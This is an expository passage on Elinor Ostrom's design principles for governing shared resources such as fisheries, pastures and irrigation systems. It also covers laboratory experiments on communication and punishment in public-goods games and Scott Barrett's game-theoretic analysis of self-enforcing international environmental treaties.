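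The fishers had good rules for sharing the beach. They used their nets in a fixed sequence, which gave each net a chance at the dawn haul, usually the best of the day. Paul Alexander, who studied the village for two years, never saw a dispute about the order, although three men were murdered during his stay.

But the same rules rewarded anyone who added a net. Each net had eight shares, so when there were 20 nets, a person with one share received 1/160 of the village's catch. Two sons who inherited that share together would get 1/320 each. If one son kept the inherited share and the other bought a share in a new net, each would get 1/168, and everyone else would get a little less. This is very close to a Tullock contest, with the year's catch as the prize and nets as the effort.

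In 1933 a new law limited the village to the 32 nets it already had, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then made it easier to sell fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets. After the fishers petitioned several times, a government official agreed in 1946 to a limit of 77, and over the next two decades the number rose by only seven.

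In 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea, who wanted to build new nets, asked the local member of parliament for help. The district revenue officer refused at first but eventually gave way. The leader of a rival faction then got more nets registered by backing the opposition's candidate, who won the next election. The two of them added 24 nets in total. For a while, the other fishers denied the new nets a turn by skipping from net 83 back to net 1. In 1966 the two sides fought at sea, and police stayed in the village for weeks to make sure the new nets were included. The national government froze the number of nets, at 108, only after this.

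Ostrom concluded that the fishers had failed because they lacked the power to enforce a limit. They understood the problem, and most wanted fewer nets, but anyone who disagreed could appeal to a politician. This account is convincing for the period after 1964, but it explains less of the earlier growth, when villagers themselves more than doubled the number of nets and the three largest owners opposed any limit. Even with full authority over the beach, the village might have struggled to agree on a limit.

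### The eight design principles

Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted, including those of mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in the Philippines. Their specific rules had little in common, but all of them shared seven design principles, and the larger ones shared an eighth.

Clear boundaries come first on Ostrom's list. Users need to know where the resource ends and who may use it. Otherwise, a crew that leaves fish in the water may only be leaving them for strangers. In the Swiss village of Törbel, which set up an association in 1483 to manage its common land, buying a farm did not give outsiders the right to graze animals on the shared pastures. Off the Turkish port of Bodrum, by contrast, profitable trawlers attracted more boats until the fleet as a whole spent more than it earned.

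A closed group can still ruin a resource, so its members also need rules that fit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute. Since 1517, Törbel has barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they can provide hay for through the winter. The rule is easy to check because the herders already count the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese. Owners with more cows usually do more of the maintenance, since otherwise they would get more cheese from each extra cow while their neighbours did the work.

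Most of the people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. They are the first to notice when a rule has stopped working, and they have little reason to adopt one that nobody can enforce. When people cannot change a bad rule in time, they may break it. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found about thirty people, some from leading households, cutting poles on common land before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late and that they would lose their vegetables if they waited.

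The fourth principle is that the people who monitor the resource and its users should be users themselves or be accountable to the users. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation required more patience the longer a defection went unnoticed. Good monitoring exposes defections sooner and reassures honest users that others are not taking advantage of them.

People who break the rules should face graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repetition and seriousness. In the Japanese villages, someone caught on closed land might have to give the guard some sake. More serious offenders paid larger fines to get back their tools and horses, and the village could eventually banish them. People given the harshest penalty for a single lapse would resent it and might stop cooperating, but penalties need to grow because persistent cheats could otherwise keep paying the same fine and breaking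 the rules.

Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, as in Valencia. Even with a simple rule, such as that every household must send one person for a day to clean the canal, people can disagree about whether a child counts or whether four hours of work is enough. If some households get away with sending children, others will stop sending their strongest workers, and the canal will silt up.

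The seventh principle is that governments should not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. In Mawelle, people who disliked the limit on nets could get officials to override it. A later version of the list, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, also includes long-term rights to the resource. Users without such rights have less reason to leave anything for next year.

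In larger systems, small groups should be nested inside bigger ones. Farmers on a side canal can arrange their own turns, but they cannot decide alone how to divide the river. Such nesting is one form of polycentric governance, in which many partly independent centres make rules at different scales. In the Mojave region of California, by contrast, a single agency tried to settle water rights across a vast area, treating its 15 separate groundwater basins as one and negotiating mainly with the largest users. After years of conflict, the agency's lawsuit was suspended in 1974, and pumping continued without limits.

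The long-lasting arrangements in the book met all the principles that applied to them, while none of the failed ones clearly met more than three.

### Who pays for the watching

In all the long-lasting cases, users put a lot of effort into monitoring one another. This is surprising because monitoring is itself a public good, so it seems to raise the same problem it is supposed to solve. Suppose a farmer loses 5 units of benefit by patrolling for a night, and the patrol prevents thefts that would have taken 1 unit from each of 100 farmers. The patrol saves the group 100 units but saves the farmer on patrol only 1, so each farmer has good reason not to patrol. Farmers who can't be relied on to leave water for others might not be expected to patrol for them either.

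Taking turns makes monitoring much easier because it concentrates the harm from a violation on one person who is there to see it, rather than spreading it thinly over the whole group. If a farmer in Valencia keeps a gate open too long, most of the loss falls on the next farmer in line, who is already standing beside the canal. The loss is large enough to be worth watching for, especially if watching takes no extra effort. The same was true of the boats at Alanya.

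Other communities rewarded people for catching offenders. The official who enforced the winter-feeding rule in Törbel kept half of the fines. In Castellón, the syndic received two thirds of a fine and the accuser one third. Some Japanese villages hired guards to patrol on horseback, and the job could be highly prestigious. A guard who profits from fines may be tempted to invent offences, or to overlook real ones for a bribe, so it matters that users can also watch the guards and dismiss them.

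Ostrom also pointed out that monitoring benefits the monitors, which earlier theories had missed. Many users are conditional cooperators, who follow the rules as long as most others do, and going on patrol lets them find out how many others are complying. Even a farmer who catches nobody learns that it is still safe to follow the rules.

This helps explain why such small fines can work. A fine of a few pennies is less than the value of the stolen water, but being caught also stops the theft, damages the thief's reputation, and shows everyone that the guards are doing their job. In a village where families will depend on each other for generations, reputation can matter much more than the fine. Small fines also do less harm when a guard makes a mistake. Ostrom later studied communication and punishment in laboratory experiments, where reputation is easier to separate from other influences.

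The players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gave up on cooperation after a single defection, but Ostrom found no community that did so. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was secretly taking wood from the common forest. People who saw the thefts kept quiet, because they sympathised and expected them to end when times improved. The thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived. People were much stricter when a single offence could do great damage. During a drought in the village of Shiwa, all the men patrolled the irrigation dikes together every night, because they couldn't trust even the guards not to break the dikes.

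### Testing the principles on other cases

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 later studies from 1 (strongly contradicts Ostrom's design principles) to 5 (strongly supports them). The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and statistical studies 3.50, but the nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33. Much of the criticism had come from abstract argument rather than field evidence.

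They also examined 77 cases, recording which principles each community met and whether it had managed its resource successfully. A case supported a principle if the community met it and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. For every principle, supporting cases outnumbered the others by at least two to one. The link with success was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for every principle except nesting, where it was significant only at 10 per cent. The evidence for clear limits on who could use a resource was stronger than the evidence for clear boundaries around the resource itself.

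The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as strongly (average score 3.97) as field studies that tested them openly (3.82). This eases the worry that researchers who know her list will look harder for its features in a thriving fishery than in a ruined one. Cause and effect are harder to establish, because villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to settle disputes and to protect their forest. Many reports also left out some of the principles, so Cox and colleagues had to test each one on a different set of cases and could not separate their effects.

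The principles may also work best in combination. Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, compared 69 cases from fishing, forestry and irrigation. Rules that suited local conditions, and a fair balance between what users put in and took out, were important in all three. Clear limits on membership mattered more for resources that move around, such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for those that stay put, such as forests. A community with little money might start with different principles depending on what it shares. Researchers have also applied the principles well beyond natural resources. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to artificial intelligence, but classifying arrangements by the principles does not test them.

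### Survivors, small groups and unequal villages

Ostrom derived the principles from arrangements that had lasted for at least a century. Other communities may have had the same features and collapsed early without leaving records. If so, studying the survivors would make the principles look more reliable than they are. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom’s Design Principles*, noted that reviews had still paid too little attention to how young institutions perform.

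Companies and cities around Los Angeles were pumping so much groundwater that the sea had begun to seep into the basins. In three basins, users went to court, negotiated limits and set up organisations to manage the water. They had met only two of Ostrom's eight design principles before these changes and met all eight afterwards. Ostrom started studying one of the basins in the early 1960s, before anyone could know whether the new arrangements would last, and decades later the limits were still working. This is better evidence for the principles than a village whose origins nobody can trace, although the users also had courts and a state government to help them.

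Most of the communities in the book were small and stable, and their members depended heavily on the shared resource. The largest had about 15,000 users, and none crossed a national border. Ostrom accepted that Hardin's gloomy prediction could be right for large resources whose users act independently and can't talk to each other, such as the Antarctic blue whale. Nesting small groups inside larger ones can extend cooperation, as it has in Valencia, but the small groups of farmers there already know how to work together. Communities with stable rules can also be too slow to change them. As labour became more expensive in Switzerland, villages that needed unanimous agreement to change their rules were slower to adjust than others.

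An arrangement can also last without being fair. In Alicante, which Ostrom counted as a success, farmers need 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly and 3.6 hectares to serve on its executive commission, but 63 per cent of the farms are smaller than one hectare. In some Japanese villages, only some households had rights to the common land. People with no say may obey because they have no choice, so a low rate of rule-breaking does not show whether they think the rules are fair.

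Communal control doesn't guarantee equality, but private ownership can be worse for poorer users. In many villages near Mawelle, a single entrepreneur bought all the shares in the nets and hired labourers to work them. That dealt with the surplus of nets, but where there was no other employer, the owner could keep wages very low.

Governments can also destroy local arrangements without meaning to. After Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, villagers who had limited their own use began to take as much as they could. In 1978 the government started returning forests to village control, with encouraging results. In Canada, fishers who feared future limits applied for licences they didn't need. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, although an estimated 11,197 people were actually fishing.

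Ostrom's theory allows for this, since its seventh principle requires governments to respect local rules. But the findings are therefore less useful to communities whose governments refuse. The theory also leaves open what happens among countries, which have no government above them to interfere or help.

### No blueprint

Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary. She later warned against using the principles as blueprints. They describe what successful rules have in common, not which rules a community should adopt.

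The irrigation systems of eastern Spain show how much the rules for sharing water can vary even between neighbours. In Valencia, farmers take the water they need in a fixed order, without knowing exactly when their turn will come. In Murcia and Orihuela, where water is scarcer, each farmer has a fixed time slot but doesn't know how much water will flow during it. Alicante has had a dam since the 1590s, so farmers can check how much water is in store before buying time at a Sunday auction. Without the dam, they would have to bid for time without knowing how much water they would get.

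Copying an organisation is also much easier than persuading people to make it work. In Sri Lanka, national officials repeatedly reorganised large irrigation schemes but could not get farmers to share water or help run the canals. At Gal Oya, a project that organised farmers from the ground up, with no fixed plan, did much better. Ostrom still rated the result as fragile, because the farmers' rights were not secure and new engineers who thought farmers had little to offer could have undone the work.

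## Communication and punishment in experiments

Villagers who share a pasture talk every day, watch one another, fine offenders and expect to stay neighbours for life. If the pasture survives, it is hard to tell which of these saved it. In a laboratory, researchers can let people talk but not fine each other, or the reverse, and compare the results. Ostrom ran some of the best-known of these experiments alongside her fieldwork.

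### Why contributions fall

Players in a public-goods game usually start by contributing about half their tokens and end by contributing very little. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which free riding always paid best. Players contributed an average of 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens at first, but in the final round 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing. Contributions may fall because people need a few rounds to work out that free riding pays. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports evidence for another explanation, which doesn't require anyone to become more selfish.

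Forty-four students in Zurich played the four-person game with 20 tokens each. Besides making an ordinary contribution, each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then selected one member of each group whose contribution was taken from the table, while the other three members' ordinary contributions counted, so any entry in the table could cost the student real money. The students played only once, so nobody could use a generous entry to build a reputation.

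Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. Thirteen students entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens but gave less and less beyond that, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

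This mix is enough to produce the usual decline. Suppose three players match what the others gave on average in the last round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees the others give an average of 8 and gives 8 in the next round. Their contributions then fall to 5.3, to 3.6 and, by the sixth round, to 1.6. Someone who saw only that round might conclude that all four were selfish. Even without a free rider, contributions would fall by almost two thirds over ten rounds if each player gave 10 per cent less than the others had just given.

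Fischbacher and his colleagues called this explanation tentative, and 44 students are too few to establish how common each type is. But the students filled in almost identical tables when asked again after the game, which suggests that their attitudes were fairly stable. For conditional cooperators, a game with the money payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma is more like an assurance game. But they can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts everyone who is still contributing.

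### Covenants and swords

Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim by letting some groups talk, others fine each other, and others do both.

Eight players each received tokens in every round, either 10 or 25 depending on the experiment. A token earned 5 units in an outside activity, or a player could invest it in a shared resource. If the group invested X tokens in the resource, it produced 23X − 0.25X² units, which the players divided in proportion to what each had invested. Compared with leaving every token outside, the group gained

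18X − 0.25X².

The group's gain reaches its maximum of 324 when the players invest 36 tokens in total, or 4.5 each. At that point, a player who invested one more token would gain about 7.6 units, although the group would lose 0.25. In equilibrium each player invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group's gain falls to 128, about two fifths of the maximum.

Ostrom (2002) summarises the results of these and related experiments in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. The table shows how much of the possible gain players with 25 tokens achieved, before and after subtracting the fines and what players paid to impose them.

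| What the players could do | Before fines and fees | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to allow fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped, although standard game theory predicts that it shouldn't, because nobody enforced the promises and the players decided anonymously. The players used the time to work out how much the group should invest and to agree on each person's share. They broke their agreements 25 per cent of the time after a single conversation, and 13 per cent of the time when they could talk repeatedly. They couldn't tell who had cheated, but they could see that someone had, and they scolded the whole group.

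Talk did more than help players work out what to do. Ostrom describes an experiment in which a researcher named Moir only told players which joint strategy would earn them the most. They changed their behaviour for one round and then went back to overusing the resource. An appeal to goodwill may work better. In *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) found that a short message of this kind could sustain high cooperation in a public-goods game over many rounds without punishment.

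Promises held up less well when players could do more damage by breaking them. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly reached 99 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 34 per cent for groups that could not talk. With 25 tokens each, groups that talked repeatedly reached 73 per cent. Ostrom compares the change from 10 tokens to 25 to giving farmers who share a forest chain saws instead of handsaws.

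Fines left players worse off when they could not talk. Players mostly fined those who had taken too much from the resource, but they also seem to have fined people they suspected of having fined them. The fines used up 28 percentage points of the possible gain, more than the extra cooperation added. After even one conversation, players had an agreement to enforce, and groups that could also fine did much better than groups that had only talked once.

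Groups that voted for their own fines rarely needed them. They broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, and the fines and fees cost just 3 percentage points. However, the 90 per cent figure covers only groups that chose to allow fines, and these may have been more determined to cooperate from the start. The comparison between 9 and 67 per cent is better evidence, because the experimenters imposed fines on both sets of groups but let only one set talk.

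Fines do not always help, even if we ignore their cost. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) studied a similar game in which the benefit of each extra unit of effort changes as people do more. Letting players punish each other raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource.

### Paying to punish a free rider

Players in Ostrom's experiments could have imposed fines for selfish reasons, to make others behave better in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter removed most of these reasons. Their 112 students played the four-person game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed with the same partners throughout, while others joined a new random group every round. Everyone knew which round would be the last. The screen listed the others' contributions in a different order each time, so nobody could track another player's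 behaviour between rounds.

After seeing the contributions, a player could assign up to ten punishment points to each other player. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. If players were purely selfish and knew which round was last, they would never pay to punish, so nobody would contribute.

If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 they would have earned by contributing. If each of the others then pays 1 token to assign the free rider one punishment point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and would have done better to contribute.

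The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. Among players who kept the same partners, 82.5 per cent gave all their tokens in the last round with punishment, but 53 per cent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Players punished mainly those who gave less than the others. When partners punished someone who had given less than the maximum, that person gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

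Punishment initially lowered groups' earnings. Groups with fixed partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, and about 20 per cent more by the end. Groups whose members changed earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, and about 10 per cent more by the end. If the game had lasted three rounds instead of ten, the results would have shown only that punishment reduced earnings.

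Deterrence does not fully explain why people paid to punish. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes an experiment by Fudenberg and Pathak that hid information from players until the last round, which did not significantly change how much they punished. In a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Gächter, players never met the same person twice, so only strangers could benefit if a free rider reformed. Players still punished, and Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at free riders was the main reason.

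### Punishing people who cooperate

People can also get angry at those who contribute. Even in Zurich, some players punished those who had given more than average. In a questionnaire afterwards, they mentioned wanting to earn more than the others and wanting revenge. Players could not see who had punished them, but they could guess that it was one of the generous contributors.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter showed in 2008 that punishment of generous contributors was much more common in some places than in others. They ran a public goods game in 16 cities with 1,120 participants, most of them students. A player could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. In Boston, players mostly punished free riders and contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, many players also punished people who had contributed more than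 they did. Contributions in Athens averaged less than 6 tokens even though punishment was possible.

When one player punishes another and the target retaliates equally, each spends 1 token to punish and loses 3 to the other's punishment. The group loses 8 tokens in total, and generous players learn to expect punishment.

Players punished contributors more often in places where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. People who don't expect fair treatment from strangers may see punishment as an attack rather than a reminder of the rules. But this explanation is much less certain than the differences in behaviour, because the study compared only 16 cities and students at one university do not represent a country.

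### When punishment helps and when it does harm

By the 2010s, researchers had found many cases in which punishment left groups better off overall and many in which it did not. They had usually changed only one or two features of the game at a time, which made the results hard to compare. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features together. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 conditions, in groups of 2 to 20 people who played for up to 30 rounds. They ran each version of the game both with and without the option to punish, and changed nothing else between the two.

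Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' tokens in a first set of experiments and from 74 to 82 per cent in a second. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. The second fall was just short of statistical significance. Players in these games contributed far more without punishment than those in Zurich had, so punishment had less room to raise contributions.

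In the first set, the effect ranged from a 43 per cent rise (from 0.56 to 0.80) to a 44 per cent fall (from 0.78 to 0.44). In the second set, which repeated each condition 8 to 12 times, it ranged from a 29 per cent rise to a 44 per cent fall. The true range is probably narrower, because the researchers estimate that a little under two-thirds of the variation between conditions was due to chance, which tends to exaggerate the most extreme results.

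Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first set of experiments and used it to predict the results of the second. To find out which features mattered most, they scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Communication mattered most by far. Scrambling the data on communication raised the prediction error by 60 per cent, and letting players chat made punishment consistently more effective. Players who can talk may agree on what deserves punishment and coordinate so they don't all punish the same person.

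The starting position of the tokens was the next most important factor, with an 18 per cent increase in prediction error. Players began with their tokens either in the common fund, from which they had to withdraw them, or in their own accounts. Starting with the tokens in the fund made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw all or nothing. The number of rounds also mattered (11.5 per cent), but longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk, and this benefit was weaker if they could see what the others had earned. The option to reward people helped consistently, though it affected the predictions less (4.6 per cent).

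The cost of punishing and the damage it did made almost no difference to the predictions. This is surprising because researchers had studied these features closely. The result may partly reflect flaws in the model. The finding about longer games is also hard to reconcile with a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, in which punishment left players better off over 50 rounds even though they could not talk. Alsobay's games lasted at most 30 rounds.

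People found it very hard to predict the results without a model. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the second set of experiments. The academics did no better than the public, and nobody in either group beat the model. Fines that worked in one agreement may therefore well have different effects in another, so it makes sense to test them on a small scale first.

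### Punishment is also a public good

Punishing a free rider, like patrolling a canal, benefits everyone in the group, including those who leave the work to others. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. In Fehr and Gächter's game, one player could remove the profit from free riding by paying 4 tokens for three punishment points. If the free rider then contributed 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three players would gain 8. The punisher would be left with a net gain of 4, while the two who had not punished would each keep the full 8. In a group that changes every round, the punisher would pay 4 and gain nothing.

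Punishing people who fail to punish doesn't solve the second-order problem, because someone has to do that punishing too. But the problem shrinks as cooperation spreads, because being willing to punish costs nothing when there is nobody to punish, whereas contributing costs money in every round. A fairly weak motive, such as anger, may therefore be enough to keep people willing to punish. Elster (2005), reviewing research by Fehr and his collaborators, counted punishment's potential to overcome the second-order problem among the research's main contributions.

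Groups can also make punishment less burdensome by acting together. In a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, people signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others do the same. This conditional pledge means that no punisher has to face an offender alone. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes experiments in which groups of ten could exchange messages, and no single player's punishment was severe enough to stop a free rider. The researchers chose groups of ten because most groups of five in their pilot studies had no free riders.

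**Pooled punishment** works more like a tax-funded police force, with members paying into an enforcement fund before anyone breaks a rule. This makes it easier to spot people who leave enforcement to others, because anyone can check who has paid, whereas nobody can tell who would punish an offender while everyone is cooperating. In a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, funds that also penalised non-payers were more stable than individual punishment but less efficient, because members had to keep paying even when nobody broke the rules. In the four-person game, a fee of 1 token per round would cost a fully cooperative group about 3 per cent of its earnings, a small loss if it prevents cooperation from collapsing.

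Reputation can remove the cost of punishing. In a 2002 experiment by Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck, players alternated between the public-goods game and rounds in which they could pay to help one another. They gave less help to people who had contributed little, and contributions stayed high. Refusing to help someone saves money, so nobody has to pay to punish low contributors. But this works only if people know who contributed and will need each other's help later.

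A group may instead choose one person to punish members. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this in 2011 with 1,543 members of Ugandan farmers' cooperatives. The farmers contributed more when they had elected the person who could punish them than when a lottery had picked that person, although the powers were the same. The researchers decided at random which groups would hold an election, which avoids the problem with the voting groups in Ostrom's experiments.

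An elected enforcer still needs a reason to do the work, and paying for each punishment can backfire. In one experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 950 people played a game in which one player received $20 and chose whether to keep it or share it equally with another. A third player could take $5 or $10 of what the first player kept, whether or not the first had shared. First players cooperated less when they knew that the third would earn a bonus for punishing. Such a bonus rewards punishing fair people as well as unfair ones. The official in Törbel who kept half of the fines had less freedom to invent offences, because the herders had already counted the cows.

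People may also prefer groups that punish. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, 84 participants chose in each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Most avoided the group with punishment at first, but nearly all had joined it by the end. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories. The original result held up in five, and the other two produced weaker results in the same direction. The option to leave matters here, because users of a single fishery or a shared atmosphere cannot join another group if they dislike how theirs treats free riders.

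### From students to organisations

Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $32 for two hours, a small sum compared with the value of a fisher's yearly catch or a company's profits. Ostrom's players broke their promises more often when they had more tokens to misuse, so evidence from games with little temptation to cheat probably overstates how much communication alone can achieve. Higher stakes might not change behavior much, however, if they raised the gains from cheating and from cooperation equally.

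Organisations may also behave differently from individuals. Chester Insko, John Schopler and other psychologists found that groups playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other usually cooperated less than individuals did. Group members can give each other excuses for being selfish, and they often expect the other group to be greedy. A company's managers may feel shame or anger, but the company has no single sense of either, and the managers answer to shareholders who were not part of the conversation.

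Players in the laboratory also know the rules and see exactly what everyone has contributed. Outside the laboratory, a fishing crew can hide part of its catch, and countries can disagree about what an agreement requires. Punishment is then more likely to fall on the innocent, as with Ostrom's mistaken inspector, and will seem less fair to those punished.

Still, these experiments establish causes in a way that a study of surviving villages cannot. Within the same two hours, the students in Zurich contributed nearly everything when they could punish and very little when they could not, though their characters and histories had not changed. Combining punishment with talk helped both in Ostrom's small groups and in the much broader tests by Alsobay and colleagues, so the benefit is less likely to depend on the details of one game.

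Outside the laboratory, people are more cautious about punishing. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how people responded when strangers broke social norms in everyday life. Laboratory players usually punish worse offences more heavily, but these bystanders did not, either by confronting the offender or by refusing to help. They also worried more about retaliation when the offence was worse. Graduated sanctions require heavier punishment for worse offences, so a group that leaves punishment to volunteers may find them least willing to punish the most serious ones.

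## Agreements between rivals with no authority above them

A government that suspects another of breaking a treaty has no police to call, whereas a bystander who is afraid to confront an offender usually does. It also could not have forced the other government to join, because treaties bind only the countries that consent to them. Scientists who agree among themselves to stop a line of research are in a similar position. Such agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep them even though no authority can compel it.

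### Why the fifth country stays out

The economist Scott Barrett has studied such agreements since the early 1990s. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he first worked out how little they may achieve, and in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he reduced the argument to a few lines of algebra.

Suppose there are ten countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, 0.3. No country cuts alone, because it would spend 1 to gain 0.3. If all ten cut, each gets 3 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 2. If k countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to cut, cutting earns each member 0.3k − 1, which is positive only if k is at least 4.

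| Members | Do they cut? | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, since each would lose 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | Yes | 2 | – |

A treaty with four members is stable. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the payoff of the country that left drops from 0.2 to 0. A fifth country would get 1.2 as an outsider but only 0.5 as a member, so it would stay out, or leave if it had already joined, because the other four would keep cutting without it. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so the stable number is four.

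The treaty therefore misses most of the possible gain. It can attract more members when each cut does less good, but the possible gain is then smaller. The next table covers 100 countries, and each cut still costs 1.

| Benefit to every country from one cut | Members of the stable treaty | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 116 | 2,900 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 85 | 500 |
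| 0.011 | 91 | 9.1 | 10 |

Countries in this model either cut or don't, but the result is much the same when they can choose how much to do. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) considers identical countries that each set a price on carbon emissions. As a group grows, the price that is best for the group rises further above what any member would choose alone, so the temptation to leave grows too. Only groups of two or three are stable, which Nordhaus calls the "small coalition paradox". *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett 2002) argues that countries will often do better with a weak treaty that everyone will accept than with a demanding one that few join.

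Repeating the game helps less than it did with two players. Patient countries could all threaten to stop cutting if one of them lapses, but the threat deters nobody unless they would carry it out, and governments can always meet and agree to carry on as before. Suppose one of the ten countries skips a year and, as punishment, must cut alone for a year while the others rest. Each of the others would gain 0.3 that year, but would gain 2 if they forgave the lapse and everyone cut, so they forgive it. If there were only four countries in the world, each would gain 0.2 by forgiving and 0.3 by punishing, so the threat would be believable.

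*How to cooperate in the emissions game* reaches a more hopeful conclusion by using a different punishment. Under its proposal, a country that falls short in one period would have to cut more in the next while the others cut less, so the punishment leaves total cuts unchanged. Under certain conditions, no country or group of countries then has any reason to break the rule. But the countries first have to agree on the total and on each one's share, which climate negotiators have found very hard.

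Barrett also found that it would make almost no difference if every country always kept the treaties it signed, because a country that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes problems with both participation and compliance in the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty from 1997. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. Under a penalty that negotiators drew up in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to consent to its own next target, so it could cancel out the penalty by asking for a loose one. It could also leave the treaty, as Canada announced in 2011 that it was doing.

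### Participation clauses, payments and trade bans

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. In the ten-country example, requiring all ten would work only if the other nine gave up when one refused, leaving the country that refused with 0 instead of 2. Tabarrok's town could build its dike under such a rule, but the nine countries could drop the clause and cut anyway. They would gain 1.7 each, and the country that refused would gain 2.7. The threat to give up is believable only if too few countries would remain to make cutting worthwhile, so the highest threshold that works is four.

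Most treaties end up with more members than they need to take effect. Barrett takes this as a sign that the clauses setting these minimums mostly help willing countries start together and do little to bring in reluctant ones. Such a clause can even give a reluctant country more bargaining power. After the United States rejected Kyoto, the treaty could hardly take effect without the other big industrial countries, and Canada and Japan would not ratify until they obtained generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb.

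Payments could in principle bring more countries into a treaty. If a fifth country joins the treaty of four, it loses 0.7, but each of the four gains 0.3, or 1.2 in total. They could pay the newcomer 0.7 and still be better off. However, each of the four would rather be the country that gets paid. Nordhaus also doubts that payments would work, because countries may never settle on how to divide the gains. Suppose three countries can share a surplus of 300 by majority vote and start with 100 each. Two of them can agree on 110 each and leave the third with 80, the third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. Payments are easier to arrange when the countries clearly differ. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries pay what it costs poor ones to comply, and they divide the bill according to a scale that the United Nations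 already used. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

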